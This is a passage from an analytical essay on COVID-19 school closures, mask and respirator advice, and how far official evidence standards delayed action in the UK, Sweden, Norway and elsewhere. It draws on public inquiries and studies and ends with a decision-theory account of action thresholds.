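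If each infected person would otherwise have infected 2.4 others, as in the mask model that Greenhalgh cited, a cut of 10 to 20 per cent would leave that number between 1.9 and 2.2, so closures alone would not have stopped the epidemic. After seven rounds of infection, however, new cases would be between 21 and 48 per cent of what they would otherwise have been. Greenhalgh used a cut of 10 per cent, the same as the lower estimate for closures, to argue that even a poor mask was worth wearing. British officials accepted this reasoning for schools almost two months before the government advised the public to cover their faces, although closing schools was a far greater burden.

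Viner told the inquiry that SAGE's advice had been reasonable and that he would have supported it. This is consistent with his review, which had found little evidence about closures and had not shown that they failed. Doctors also feared that COVID-19 would overwhelm British intensive care as it had in Italy.

The larger gap concerned the harm that closures could do. When the modellers gave assurance that closures would not make matters worse, they were referring only to the epidemic. *School closure in response to epidemic outbreaks* (Kneale, O'Mara-Eves and colleagues, 2020) found that earlier reviews had also concentrated on infections, although schools do much else for children and families. Viner recalled that officials thought of children mainly as carriers of disease and gave much less thought to harm done to them. Just as a panel overlooks the protection of others if it assesses masks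 only by infections among wearers, advisers who assessed closures only by infections overlooked most of the harm.

The government had also not prepared to reduce the harm from closing schools. The education department received advice on 4 February that mass closures might happen, but a witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the department did little detailed planning for a full closure until quite late. The BBC's *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears* reports that planning began the day before the decision. Jon Coles, another witness, called this an "extraordinary dereliction of duty". Gavin Williamson, the education secretary at the time, rejected that description when the inquiry put it to him.

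Officials also neglected intermediate options. Viner had found influenza papers on school rotas, where half the pupils attend in the morning and half in the afternoon, or the halves alternate weeks. He and colleagues wanted modellers to examine rotas for COVID-19, but he did not believe anyone had commissioned the work. He understood that officials thought rotas impractical because parents might struggle with the timetable and schools might lack teachers. Those were serious difficulties, but without estimates of how much rotas would reduce infections, nobody could tell whether they were worth overcoming.

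### Sweden and the countries that closed

Many governments closed their schools within a few days of each other, and local evidence does not explain the timing. According to *Reopening Schools during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Malta closed its schools on 13 March with 12 confirmed cases and no deaths, and France did so three days later with 6,633 cases and 148 deaths. Malta's decision may have been sensible, since SAGE thought early closures worked best. But the similar timing suggests that governments were reacting to Italy and to each other as much as to their own outbreaks.

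*The COVID-19 pandemic and the Swedish strategy* (Lindström, 2020) compares Sweden's policy with those of Denmark, Norway and Finland, which closed most of their schools in mid-March. Sweden kept schools open for younger pupils, but its upper secondary schools, for pupils of about 16 and over, and its universities moved to distance teaching on 18 March. Johan Giesecke, a former state epidemiologist who was advising the public health agency, said in April that Sweden had decided in January that its measures should be evidence-based. He said that for border closures, school closings and distancing "there's almost no science behind most of this".

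Lindström, a specialist in social medicine at Lund University, considers this a misuse of evidence-based medicine. He argues that a new disease arrives before any trials of measures against it, so authorities should rely on observational studies, experience and caution. Giesecke, an adviser, cited the lack of evidence as a reason not to act, which is a clear example of what the critics describe.

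Still, Sweden did not apply that standard consistently, because it had no better evidence for sending 17-year-olds home than 10-year-olds. But 17-year-olds can study alone, whereas sending young children home can keep their parents from work, including nurses. Sweden's policy on schools makes more sense as a judgement about the harm closures would do than as a demand for trials. Its death toll that spring was much higher than its neighbours', but this does not show that open schools were to blame, since Sweden also kept restaurants, bars and many workplaces open.

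### Reopening and the burden of proof

Once schools had closed, the burden of proof fell on people who wanted them open. Nordic countries began to reopen schools in April and May. In England, the government planned to bring back some year groups on 1 June, but people feared a second wave. Viner and the modeller Jasmina Panovska-Griffiths therefore modelled the plan and found that schools could reopen without causing a second wave if testing and contact tracing worked well.

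Advocates of reopening schools had to show that the epidemic would stay under control, a higher standard than anyone had set for closing them in March 2020, when it was enough that closures would probably reduce infections somewhat and would not make the epidemic worse. Both decisions depended on how much schools contributed to transmission, which researchers did not know at either time.

Researchers knew more about children by the summer. Viner and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found that people under 20 had 44 per cent lower odds than adults of catching the virus from an infected contact, but they could not tell whether infected children passed it on less often. A survey of the English schools that opened in June found almost no infections. Viner pointed out that this could mean either that the virus spread very little in schools or that very little of it was circulating after the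 lockdown. Most secondary pupils stayed at home until September, partly because officials worried about how much teenagers mixed outside class. Viner thought this delay was a mistake. He is now chief scientific adviser to the education department, though he gave evidence in a personal capacity.

New York City set an explicit threshold for closing its schools. In November 2020 it closed them because 3 per cent of coronavirus tests across the city were positive, although testing inside the schools had found few infections. Restaurants could still serve customers indoors. The threshold was easy to apply, but it measured infection across the city rather than the benefit of closing schools.

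There was a case for putting the burden of proof on those who wanted schools open, because infections can multiply quickly, teachers had no vaccine in 2020, and a government that reopened schools too soon might have had to close them again. But the harm from closure accumulates each week, and lack of time to study the question becomes a weaker excuse. An authority that closes schools on thin evidence should therefore expect to have to justify keeping them closed. Barosa and colleagues propose reviewing such a policy at three, six and twelve months. Even three months seems long for schools, since it is about a third of a school year.

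### What closures achieved

Sweden's partial closure gave researchers an unusually good comparison, because lower secondary schools stayed open while upper secondary schools moved online. Jonas Vlachos, Edvin Hertegård and Helena Svaleryd (2021) used national registers to link pupils and teachers to their families, and counted laboratory-confirmed infections up to the summer holidays of 2020. They compared parents whose youngest child was in the last year of lower secondary school with parents whose youngest was in the first year of upper secondary. The children were only about a year apart in age, and their families lived under the same national rules. Vlachos and colleagues also compared teachers at the two levels, and their partners.

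| Group | Odds of infection with open schools relative to closed schools | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1.17 | 1.03 to 1.32 |
| Teachers | 2.01 | 1.52 to 2.67 |
| Teachers' partners | 1.29 | 1.00 to 1.67 |

Closing the lower secondary schools would have prevented roughly one in seven of the infections among these parents and half of those among the teachers. Vlachos and colleagues concluded that open schools made little difference to the overall epidemic but that teachers needed better protection. Because they compared groups within one society, they could not count infections that school families passed to everyone else, including the comparison families. Tests were also scarce that spring. The results concern teenagers and the original virus, so they may not apply to younger children or to later, more contagious variants.

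Japan's prime minister asked all schools to close at the beginning of March, but municipalities made their own decisions, and their choices differed in April and May. Kentaro Fukumoto, Charles McClean and Kuninori Nakagawa (2021) matched each municipality with open schools to the most similar one with closed schools and compared their case numbers. They found no evidence that closures had reduced the spread of the virus. But Japan had only about 17,000 confirmed cases by the end of May, an average of ten for each of its roughly 1,700 municipalities, and nearly a third were in Tokyo. With so few infections, it would have been very hard to detect an effect even if closures had prevented one in seven of them. The study is better evidence that closures achieved little where the virus was rare than that they achieve little in general.

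Comparisons between countries produced much larger estimates. Jan Brauner and colleagues (2021) modelled the first wave in 41 countries and estimated that closing schools and universities together cut the reproduction number by 38 per cent (interval 16 to 54 per cent). They could not separate schools from universities, because most governments closed both at about the same time. People may also have become more careful in the same weeks for other reasons. The Swedish comparison handles these problems better, but unlike the international one it cannot measure wider effects on the epidemic. Viner judged from two later reviews that schools made a limited contribution to transmission. The evidence supports that for 2020, though closures could well have helped when infections were high and schools took few precautions.

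### What closures cost

The best summary of the lost learning comes from Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Per Engzell (2023), who combined 42 studies from 15 countries. They found that pupils had fallen behind by about 35 per cent of what they normally learn in a school year. This equals 0.14 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.17), a standard deviation being a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. The deficit was larger in mathematics than in reading and larger among poorer children. It appeared early in the pandemic and had changed little by the latest studies, in 2022.

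Maciej Jakubowski, Tomasz Gajderowicz and Harry Patrinos (2025) later compared 2022 results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, with earlier trends. They also found a fall of 0.14 standard deviations in mathematics, with larger losses where schools had closed for longer. They described this fall as roughly seven months of learning, about twice the earlier figure, although the measured losses are the same size. The figures in months differ because they depend on how much one assumes pupils learn in a normal year, so they are less certain than they look.

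Neither figure isolates the effect of closures, because pupils also lost learning through illness, disrupted families and absent teachers. Sweden provides a partial check because its primary schools stayed open. Anna Eva Hallin and colleagues (2022) examined reading tests taken by about 97,000 children in the first three years of primary school and found no loss. But Sweden's average PISA score in mathematics fell by 20 points between 2018 and 2022, compared with about 15 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Swedish pupils tested in 2022 had been in lower secondary school in the spring of 2020, when it was open. Open schools seem to have protected young children's reading, but something besides closures was lowering teenagers' scores.

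Other costs are harder to measure. Chaabane, Doraiswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of COVID-19 School Closure on Child and Adolescent Health*, found only ten studies up to September 2020, which described children who had lost school meals, health care and help with disabilities. Barosa and colleagues cite a German natural experiment in which young people's mental health suffered more where schools closed for longer. Viner told the inquiry that teachers often notice when a child is in danger at home, and that closures removed this protection just as health visitors and social workers were moving to other duties. He acknowledged that much of the research on long-term harm is of low quality and that academics still dispute how much of the decline in mental health was due to lockdown.

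The evidence that closures harmed children was therefore mostly observational too. In March 2020 officials had more reason to be confident that closures would harm children than about how large the harm would be. They could know without a trial that children learn less without school, just as they could know that fabric stops some particles.

### The trials

Researchers registered more than 2,500 controlled trials of drugs against COVID-19, but Barosa and colleagues report that nobody had completed a randomised trial of school closures by May 2023.

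In the spring of 2020, Atle Fretheim and colleagues at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health proposed a randomised trial of reopening schools. Norway planned to bring pupils back in stages, so some would have returned before others anyway. Choosing at random which schools opened first would have let researchers compare infections around open schools with infections around those still closed. The trial did not go ahead, and a register lists it as withdrawn without giving a reason. Norway's youngest pupils returned at the end of April.

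Norway's low infection rate would have limited what such a trial could show. Suppose one in 2,000 people in the families of pupils at closed schools caught the virus during the trial. By the formula used earlier for masks, detecting a 20% rise would take about 860,000 people in each arm, which adds up to nearly a third of Norway's population. It would take even more if infections clustered by school. Detecting a doubling would take about 47,000 in each arm before allowing for clustering. A trial could not have measured a small effect, but it might have shown whether reopening caused the large rise in infections that many people feared.

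Researchers in England did complete a trial in schools, on a narrower question. In early 2021, pupils who had been in contact with a case had to stay at home for ten days, so one infection could send a whole class home. Bernadette Young, David Eyre and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 201 secondary schools and colleges either to keep this rule or to offer contacts daily rapid tests for a week and let those who tested negative attend. The trial ran from April to June.

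COVID-19 caused absence on 1.92 per cent of school days in the isolation schools and 1.56 per cent in the testing schools. After adjustment, the absence rate with testing was 0.80 times the rate with isolation, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.54 to 1.19, so chance could explain the difference. For confirmed infections with symptoms, the ratio was 0.96 (95 per cent interval 0.75 to 1.22), so daily testing was unlikely to have increased these infections by more than about a fifth. Fewer than half of the eligible contacts took part in the testing, which diluted any effect. Less than 2 per cent of tested contacts were infected, so nearly all the pupils sent home under the old rule had missed school without having the virus.

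The English trial took ten weeks and involved schools across the country. It shows that researchers can randomise school policy during an epidemic, at least when schools are open and the choice is between two moderate rules. Parents or ministers might not have accepted a lottery over closure itself.

### Whether it is ethical to randomise schools

Barosa and colleagues argue that uncertainty about whether a public health measure works is a reason to study it, and a stronger reason when people have no choice about complying. They are answering the objection that precaution makes trials unnecessary because a government facing grave danger should simply act. They accept that precaution may justify acting at the start. Their reply is particularly convincing for schools, because closing them also posed a grave danger to children.

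Others object that a trial is ethical only under equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain or divided about which option is better. Rochelle Walensky, then director of the CDC, said a lack of equipoise was why nobody would have proposed a mask trial. Barosa and colleagues reply that many experts had changed their minds without strong new evidence, and that health agencies still disagreed. The disagreement over schools was plain in the spring of 2020, since Denmark and Sweden had adopted opposite policies for young children within the same week.

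One objection to running trials in an emergency is that results arrive too late to be useful. Barosa and colleagues point out that some vaccine trials produced results in less than two months, and that researchers could write and approve generic protocols before the next emergency. Trials would still have been too slow for the first school closures, which SAGE wanted immediately, but they could have informed reopening, which governments planned weeks ahead.

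The effect of school closures was also hard to isolate because many other measures were in force at the same time. Barosa and colleagues recommend giving two groups the same set of measures except for one, as cancer researchers do when they add a drug to a standard treatment. This works in principle, but pupils from different schools mix on buses, in sports clubs and at home, so infections from an open school also reach the families of a closed one. Assigning whole towns instead of individual schools would reduce this mixing but make the results less precise.

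Consent is the hardest problem. A head teacher can agree to take part for a school, and parents can refuse a test for their child, but nobody can ask every grandparent or bus passenger who might catch the virus as a result. One answer is that governments closed and opened schools for everyone without asking anyone's consent, and a lottery exposes fewer people to whichever choice is worse. This answer is persuasive when officials don't know which choice is worse, and when limited staff or a staged plan means that some schools must wait anyway. It is less persuasive if officials believe one option is clearly safer, because they would then be assigning some families to the option they think is less safe. A trial of closure would therefore have been easiest to defend during reopening and hardest in mid-March 2020.

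### Which way the evidence standard worked

More than 100 governments closed schools without a trial, relying on models, an analogy with influenza and fear of what was happening in Italy. These closures do not fit the claim that demands for trials slowed precautionary action. If Britain closed its schools too late, such demands were not the cause. According to the BBC's *Former education secretary expresses regret over school Covid policy*, Williamson regretted that schools had not closed sooner, but explained that government policy had been to keep them open and that his department could not prepare for closure without Downing Street's approval. Giesecke's argument in Sweden comes closest to what the critics describe, but even Sweden sent its older pupils home without trial evidence.

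Uncertainty delayed the reopening of schools by keeping the existing policy in place, as it had with masks. This time the existing policy was the restrictive one, so children stayed at home while the evidence was incomplete. People who wanted proof before reopening seldom asked for a randomised trial, so the delay was not a failure of evidence-based medicine in particular. If authorities had demanded good evidence for continuing closures as well as for ending them, some schools would probably have reopened earlier.

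Defenders of strict standards can therefore cite schools as a case where acting without proof did harm, but their argument is weaker for the first weeks, when hospitals were close to collapse and nobody knew how the virus spread among children. CRAE's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a summary by a children's rights group, reports that Hallett found the decision of 18 March hasty and based on limited evidence that closures would curb infections. It also quotes Michael Gove, a former cabinet minister, admitting that the government "did not pay enough attention" to the effect on children. Better preparation would have addressed both failings without delaying the closure.

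Hallett has not yet reported on children and young people, the subject of the inquiry's Module 8. She held hearings from 29 September to 23 October 2025, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule* (2026) schedules her report for the first half of 2027. Viner asked her to ensure that someone is responsible for speaking up for children in the next emergency, and that modellers estimate the harms of closing schools as well as the infections that closures prevent.

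## Was the evidence standard the cause of the delay?

The school closures show that governments could act within days on weak evidence. Authorities that cited missing trials against masks or respirators may therefore have had other reasons for waiting. If the evidence standard was what held them back, the record should show three things:

- A body treats measures with similar evidence alike, after allowing for what each one costs.
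- It changes its advice when the evidence changes, and otherwise leaves it alone.
- Authorities that accept weaker evidence act sooner than those that want more, given a similar outbreak.

### Similar evidence, unequal treatment

| Measure | Evidence in spring 2020 | Official decision |
|---|---|---|
| Handwashing | Trials found somewhat less respiratory illness in general, but no firm effect on influenza | Agencies recommended it from the start |
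| Surface cleaning | Live virus on surfaces in the laboratory; almost no sign that surfaces caused many infections | Agencies recommended it |
| Distancing | Observational studies, and the belief that droplets fall within a metre or two | Agencies recommended it early |
| Lockdown | Models, and the experience of China and Italy | Norway, Denmark and the UK imposed one in March; Sweden did not |
| Public masks | Inconclusive influenza trials, filtration tests, observational studies | The WHO recommended them from June, Norway from August |
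| Respirators on ordinary wards | Much better filtration; no clear advantage in influenza trials | British guidance limited them mainly to listed procedures |

Nobody had yet published a trial of any of these measures against COVID-19. The evidence for handwashing was the strongest, but only slightly stronger than the evidence for masks. The review by Xiao and colleagues that pooled the influenza trials of masks also covered hand hygiene, and it found no good evidence that either had a substantial effect on influenza. Agencies made handwashing a first line of defence and told healthy people that they did not need masks.

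Surface cleaning had less evidence behind it than masks did. The risk communication specialist Peter Sandman (2022), in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge*, recalls that officials were reluctant to discourage it even though there was virtually no evidence that surfaces were a significant source of infection. In the rotating drum experiment, researchers also found live virus on plastic and steel up to three days later. That result was no closer to real-life infection than the air result, which the WHO dismissed as artificial.

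Unequal treatment can be reasonable if the favoured measure is easier to carry out or is expected to achieve more. Soap was plentiful in March 2020, but surgical masks were not. Lockdown was by far the most burdensome measure in the table, but it was also expected to have the largest effect at a time when hospitals faced collapse. A government may accept weaker evidence for that reason. Neither argument explains why agencies accepted laboratory findings about surfaces more readily than filtration tests of cloth.

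The Norwegian Institute of Public Health came closer to applying one standard throughout. According to *Scientization Under Pressure* (Christensen and Lægreid, 2022), the institute was sceptical of border restrictions, school closures and masks, and it opposed a ban on staying at holiday cottages. In each case it doubted that the measure would achieve much. A general dislike of restrictions would also explain these positions, but not the institute's warning in June 2020 against exempting foreign workers from quarantine. Ministers granted the exemption after lobbying by industry and trade unions. The institute also had reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence, such as the harm to vulnerable children when schools closed.

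### Advice that changed without new trials

In later waves, Swedish authorities introduced household quarantine, acted against crowding in shops and recommended masks on public transport, all of which they had rejected in the spring of 2020. Sweden's official inquiry, the Corona Commission, found in *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021) that the authorities had mostly not justified these reversals with new knowledge.

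Norway's institute also came to support masks, citing the rise in infections. This is consistent with its June 2020 calculation of how many people would have to wear masks to prevent one infection. That number falls as the virus spreads, so the institute did not need new evidence about masks to change its position.

The CDC and the WHO changed their advice on masks in response to new evidence, but neither had a new trial, so a trial was evidently not necessary.

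When an authority reverses its position without new evidence, either it never cared about the evidence as much as it claimed, or it did care and later lowered its standard. If it lowered its standard, the old one may well have caused the delay. The timing alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Sweden was also slow to change advice that depended little on trial evidence. Its Public Health Agency told contact tracers to look for people a patient had met in the previous 24 hours. International experts were recommending 48 hours by the spring of 2020, but the agency did not adopt this until late February 2021. Its delay over this technical detail suggests that it may have been slow to revise its advice whatever its evidence standard.

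### Sweden and Norway in March 2020

Comparing Sweden and Norway is the best test of whether a lower evidence standard leads to faster action. They are neighbours with similar institutions, and people returning from skiing holidays in Italy and Austria brought the virus to both.

Johan Giesecke gave the clearest statement of the Swedish standard in a CNN interview on 17 April, which Lindström quotes. He said that Sweden chose evidence-based measures in January, and that very few of the measures other countries were taking had "a shred of evidence" behind them. He made an exception for handwashing, whose value he said people had known for 150 years or more.

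Giesecke was describing a government decision three months after the event, and other evidence casts doubt on whether ministers decided anything so definite. According to the Corona Commission's *Summary* (2022) of its final report, the government published a "strategy" on its website on 7 April, but the text was very general and ministers never formally adopted it. The standard did have a legal basis, since Sweden's Communicable Diseases Act requires measures to be proportionate and based on "science and proven experience". That wording does not require trials, and experience of earlier epidemics could satisfy it.

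The Corona Commission concluded that a "demand for evidence" had initially shaped the Public Health Agency's position, and that the agency therefore introduced few measures and introduced them late. Sweden limited public gatherings to 500 people on 12 March but did not lower the limit to 50 until 29 March. The commission thought that restaurants, shopping centres and other indoor meeting places should have closed temporarily in mid-March. But it endorsed the reliance on voluntary advice and the decision to keep schools open for younger pupils.

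The commission also attributed the delay to the agency's "defensive view" of the chances of slowing the virus. Giesecke believed almost everyone would eventually catch it. Officials who believe this will see little point in strict measures, however strong the evidence that the measures work.

Norway acted on less evidence. On 12 March its Directorate of Health, the agency that coordinates the health response in a crisis, closed schools, gyms, pubs and cultural venues. In *Kommisjonens hovedbudskap* (2021), Norway's inquiry, Koronakommisjonen, judged that the directorate was right to decide then instead of waiting for more knowledge, although little was known about the effects of such measures. The commission said it had no basis for judging whether the directorate had chosen the right combination of measures. It also criticised the package as poorly prepared and found no written record of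 the deliberations behind it.

Interviews with the people involved support this account of a government acting on precaution. In *Crisis decision-making inside the core executive*, Askim and Christensen (2022) found that urgency and precaution were the government's main considerations. Christensen and Lægreid report that the health minister, Bent Høie, told the inquiry he would rather face criticism for doing too much than too little. In slides, the inquiry's chair, Kvinnsland (2021), adds that public anxiety was growing, trust in the authorities was falling, and both the health minister and the prime minister's office pressed for a broad package.

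So far the comparison supports the critics, because the country with the lower standard moved faster, but Norway had cautious experts too. In early March its Institute of Public Health (Folkehelseinstituttet) wanted to wait until May or June to introduce major measures. The institute did not attend the 12 March meeting that decided on the closure, and it had fifteen minutes to assess the directorate's proposals. It later wrote in a response to the inquiry that many important decisions had rested on much less thorough assessments than it normally requires, though often for legitimate reasons.

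The two countries therefore differed less in what their infection experts wanted than in who made the decision. In Norway, ministers and the directorate went further than the institute advised. The Swedish government accepted its agency's assessments with little criticism until late autumn. The agency's demand for evidence delayed action in Sweden because the government let the agency lead the response.

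Sweden's economic policy supports the same conclusion. In March 2020 the government and the central bank acted quickly to protect firms and households, and the Corona Commission praised them for putting speed before precision. By the end of the year the government had used only about half of the more than 300 billion kronor set aside. Ministers led this effort themselves, and many people remembered the financial crisis of a decade earlier. It was also an easier kind of precaution, because the treasury keeps any money it does not spend, while a restaurant cannot recover the business it loses by closing needlessly.

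It is clearer that Sweden delayed than that the delay caused additional deaths. By 21 July 2020, Sweden had reported about 550 deaths per million people and Norway about 47. Lindström argues that a larger initial outbreak cannot explain such gaps. Sweden had reported only 1.5 times as many deaths as Denmark at the end of March, but nine times as many by July. His argument is persuasive about the spring as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of any particular measure.

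In The Local's *Norway 'could have controlled infection without lockdown'* (2020), Camilla Stoltenberg, the director of Norway's public health institute, says that milder measures might have had the same effect as the closure. The Week's *Norway health chief claims coronavirus could have been controlled without lockdown* quotes the institute's estimate that each infected person was already infecting only about 1.1 others when the closure began. The institute made that estimate in hindsight, so officials could not have relied on it on 12 March. In Sweden, mobile phone data show that people were moving around less even before the agency advised them to. Bjornland, Jensen and Thorsrud (2024) find surprisingly little agreement among researchers about how much official measures achieved and how much people's own caution did.

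Masks do not fit the pattern. The Norwegian government closed schools on a precautionary basis in March but did not recommend masks until the middle of August, and then only in and around Oslo, for people who could not keep a metre apart. Christensen and Lægreid think it probably recommended them because so many other countries already had. A government willing to act without proof still has to choose its measures, and it can be slow to adopt some of them.

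### Early masking in East Asia

Greenhalgh says precaution worked in East Asia. She says governments there introduced masks early in case they helped, while western governments dismissed the practice as a cultural quirk. The Norwegian Government conceded part of this when it told parliament that Norway had been used to Asian countries handling outbreaks differently and had to recognise that the western approach was not adequate.

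Several East Asian societies also had advantages unrelated to how much proof their officials wanted. They had learned from the 2003 SARS outbreak how dangerous a coronavirus could be. Taiwan stopped exporting masks in January 2020 and rationed them at home, so that public use did not leave its hospitals short. Many people in the region already wore a mask when they had a cold. In Hong Kong nearly everyone was wearing one months before the government made masks compulsory, so an official evidence standard can't explain why they did.

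Singapore is an exception. SARS had hit it hard, but until early April 2020 its government told healthy people not to wear masks. It then recognised that people without symptoms could spread the virus, dropped that advice and made masks compulsory within two weeks. Experience of SARS was evidently not enough to produce early masking, and a belief about who was infectious could delay it there as it did in Europe. The region's low death rates are therefore weak evidence about masks, and even weaker evidence about evidence standards.

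### Other causes of delay

Shortages were the most tangible obstacle. Norwegian officials had known since their review of the 2003 SARS outbreak that protective equipment would be hard to obtain in a pandemic. Yet "the warehouses were almost empty", according to the inquiry's chair, quoted in The Local's *Was Norway ill prepared for the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021). Sweden had run down its emergency stockpiles over several years. Use of some equipment rose by several hundred per cent when the virus arrived, and stocks ran out within days. An agency facing such shortages had a good reason not to advise the public to buy surgical masks.

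Shortages explain much less about cloth masks, which people could make at home. The shortages also did not last. The Corona Commission thought Sweden should have recommended masks indoors and on public transport as soon as supplies recovered. By 2021 Norway had enough respiratory protection for an estimated 400 years of normal use.

Pandemic plans built for influenza also slowed the response. Norway's plan assumed that much of the population would fall ill. It advised against closing borders, quarantining suspected cases and, in principle, restricting people's activities. Sweden had also planned for influenza, so it had not foreseen a need for large-scale testing. These plans help to explain why so many western governments were slow in February, but they do not explain the differences in March, because Norway abandoned its plan within days. The Norwegian Government later said that its most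 important decisions had not followed existing plans.

For airborne transmission, the best-documented cause of the delay is the inherited belief that the virus spread through droplets. Sandman suggests a link between this belief and doubts about whether people without symptoms spread the virus. Such people seldom cough or sneeze, but they do breathe out fine particles, so an agency that doubted they spread the virus had less reason to consider airborne spread. The WHO was slow to accept both airborne transmission and transmission by people without symptoms.

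Sandman also offers reasons why the WHO was slow to correct itself. It sees its task as certifying what most experts believe, so its statements lag when knowledge changes quickly. It was wary of alarming people again because politicians had accused it of exaggerating after it declared a swine flu pandemic in 2009 that turned out to be mild. It also finds mistakes hard to admit. Jody Lanard, Sandman's wife and colleague, drafted six guidelines for the WHO on communicating during outbreaks, and in 2005 the member states adopted all but the one about acknowledging and apologising for errors.

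Sandman inferred motives from the agency's public behaviour and his long experience of it, so his account is plausible but unproven. The minutes of Britain's IPC Cell are more direct evidence of the same reluctance. The warning that changing the advice might make staff doubt their earlier protection was an argument for keeping the old advice even if it was wrong.

Sandman also says that health agencies judge evidence on a sliding scale, trusting studies whose conclusions suit their policy and finding faults in the methods of those that don't. This would explain the unequal treatment of surfaces and air better than a fixed standard would. On this view, agencies start with a preferred policy and use the demand for evidence to protect it.

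Cost and legal duties may have influenced decisions about respirators. An official finding that the virus was airborne would have strengthened the argument that employers had to provide respirators, and hospitals would have had to buy them and test their fit. Health services therefore had a motive to resist the finding, but that is weak evidence that they did. Members of the IPC Cell openly raised more practical objections, about stocks and about staff who would fail a fit test.

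Officials also made assumptions about what people would tolerate. The Swedish government and its public health agency insisted that measures be acceptable to the public and sustainable over a long period. That made sense for a lockdown lasting months, but it was a poor reason to leave restaurants open in the first critical weeks, when Swedes were already staying home voluntarily.

Some delays had nothing to do with doubts about a measure. Swedish regional councils and the national government argued over who was responsible for testing people outside hospitals and who should pay. Large-scale testing did not begin until the first wave was over, and the Corona Commission called this a "complete failure".

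Britain's second lockdown is a similar case. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings on political decisions. In autumn 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions, and England locked down only after it had lost control of the virus. By then the government had seen infections fall during the first lockdown, so a shortage of evidence was a much weaker excuse than in March. In the spring, government scientists had advised holding restrictions back until nearer the peak, partly to build up immunity in the population. They based that advice on a theory about timing rather than a demand for trials.

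### Cause, condition or excuse

An evidence standard can cause a delay by itself, contribute to it, or merely justify it afterwards. When it contributes, it holds a measure back only in combination with something else, such as a mistaken belief or a government that defers to its experts.

Based on the record, we can be highly confident that the evidence standard did not delay school closures. In Norway, the institute asking for evidence wanted schools open, and the prime minister, Erna Solberg, later named the closures among the early measures she regretted. Few people asked for trials before reopening, so the standard had at most a small part in the delay in reopening schools.

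The evidence standard contributed to the delay in recognizing airborne transmission, but the main cause was the belief that the virus spread mainly through droplets. Agencies required stronger evidence for airborne spread than for droplet spread, which kept that belief in place. If they had applied the same standard to both routes, they would have had to say in the spring of 2020 that they did not know how the virus mainly spread. Public documents clearly show the double standard, which justifies fairly high confidence that the belief came first. It is much less certain how far fear of alarming people or of admitting a mistake prolonged the delay.

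For public masking, the answer changed in early April 2020. Until the end of March, the WHO's demand for evidence mostly served to justify advice it had other reasons to give. It thought that people without symptoms spread little infection and that health workers needed the masks, and either belief would have been enough for it to advise healthy people against wearing them. In early April, the CDC recommended cloth masks on evidence that was also available to the WHO. A lower standard would probably have led the WHO to recommend masks some weeks sooner, so from then on the standard contributed to the delay and may have caused it. I have only moderate confidence in this conclusion, because the WHO advises every country and also had to consider places with few cases or few masks.

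Once supplies had recovered, shortage became a weaker excuse for Sweden's delay over masks. Lindström writes that Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, often answered questions about masks by saying that no evidence existed. Sweden later reversed its position without new knowledge, which suggests that the evidence of 2020 would have been enough for an agency willing to accept it. The official inquiry attributes Sweden's slow response overall to the demand for evidence, but the demand could have this effect only because the government was deferential. It was therefore a contributing condition, and the comparison with Norway makes this one of the firmer conclusions.

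The IPC Cell's refusal to recommend respirators in December 2020 is the strongest sign that the evidence standard contributed to the delay. Public Health England and the cell's other members had the same evidence and faced the same shortages, yet only Public Health England recommended respirators. But it did not run the hospitals that would have had to find the respirators and test their fit, so a lower standard also placed less of a burden on it. With ample stocks and enough fit testers, the cell might have agreed even without better evidence. The standard was certainly more than an excuse, but the minutes cannot show whether it would have led to the refusal on its own.

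## How much evidence is enough: weighing the two errors and the cost of waiting

People who have the same evidence, as the members of the IPC Cell did, can agree on how likely a measure is to work and still disagree about whether that is likely enough to justify adopting it. Decision theory gives a method for calculating that threshold from how bad it would be to adopt a measure that doesn't work and how bad it would be to forgo one that does.

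### The action threshold

Suppose a measure either works or does not, and an authority thinks it works with probability p. If the authority adopts it and it works, people gain a net benefit B, which is what remains after subtracting the measure's costs. If the authority adopts it and it does not work, people suffer a net loss C. Leaving things as they are counts as zero. On average, adopting the measure brings

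p × B − (1 − p) × C

and this is above zero when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the clinical version in 1975, for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before they know what is wrong. In their version, p is the probability that the patient has the disease, B is the benefit of treating someone who has it, and C is the harm of treating someone who does not.

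Suppose two measures would each bring a benefit of 20 units if they worked. The units could be days of healthy life, as long as benefit and harm are measured in the same ones. The first measure would do 1 unit of harm if it failed, so its threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. The second would do 10 units of harm, so its threshold is 10 ÷ 30, or about 33 per cent. If the evidence suggests that each has a 20 per cent chance of working, the authority should adopt the first and reject the second.

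This partly answers Matthews, who asked why officials had demanded trials of hydroxychloroquine but not of masks. An authority that applies the same formula to both measures treats them consistently, even though the formula will often require different amounts of proof. To justify requiring less proof for masks, the authority would have to show that a failed mask policy does less harm than a useless drug.

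The formula does not include current practice, so officials who keep schools closed need as good a reason as officials who close them, apart from the burden of the change itself. B and C also change over time. In Norway in June 2020, for example, the low infection rate made B close to zero for masks, which raised the threshold.

### Statistical significance as a fixed standard

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a measure with no effect would produce a result at least that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. This threshold does not depend on B or C, so it is the same for a cloth mask and a lockdown. People often misread the 5 per cent as the probability that the measure is useless.

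An authority might instead insist on being 95 per cent sure that a measure works. Under the formula, that threshold is right only if C is 19 times B, meaning that acting needlessly is 19 times as bad as failing to act when the measure works. That ratio may be reasonable for a toxic drug with a slight benefit, but it is hard to defend for a cloth mask.

The pooled influenza trials of masks show how much the two standards can differ. Their risk ratio of 0.78 was not statistically significant. Yet someone who began with no opinion and took the trials at face value would conclude that masks had about an 87 per cent chance of reducing infections at all, and about a 74 per cent chance of reducing them by at least a tenth. A sceptic might halve the second figure to 37 per cent because the trials had flaws and concerned a different virus. That is still far above the threshold for the cheap measure,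 but only just above the threshold for the costly one.

### What a week's wait costs

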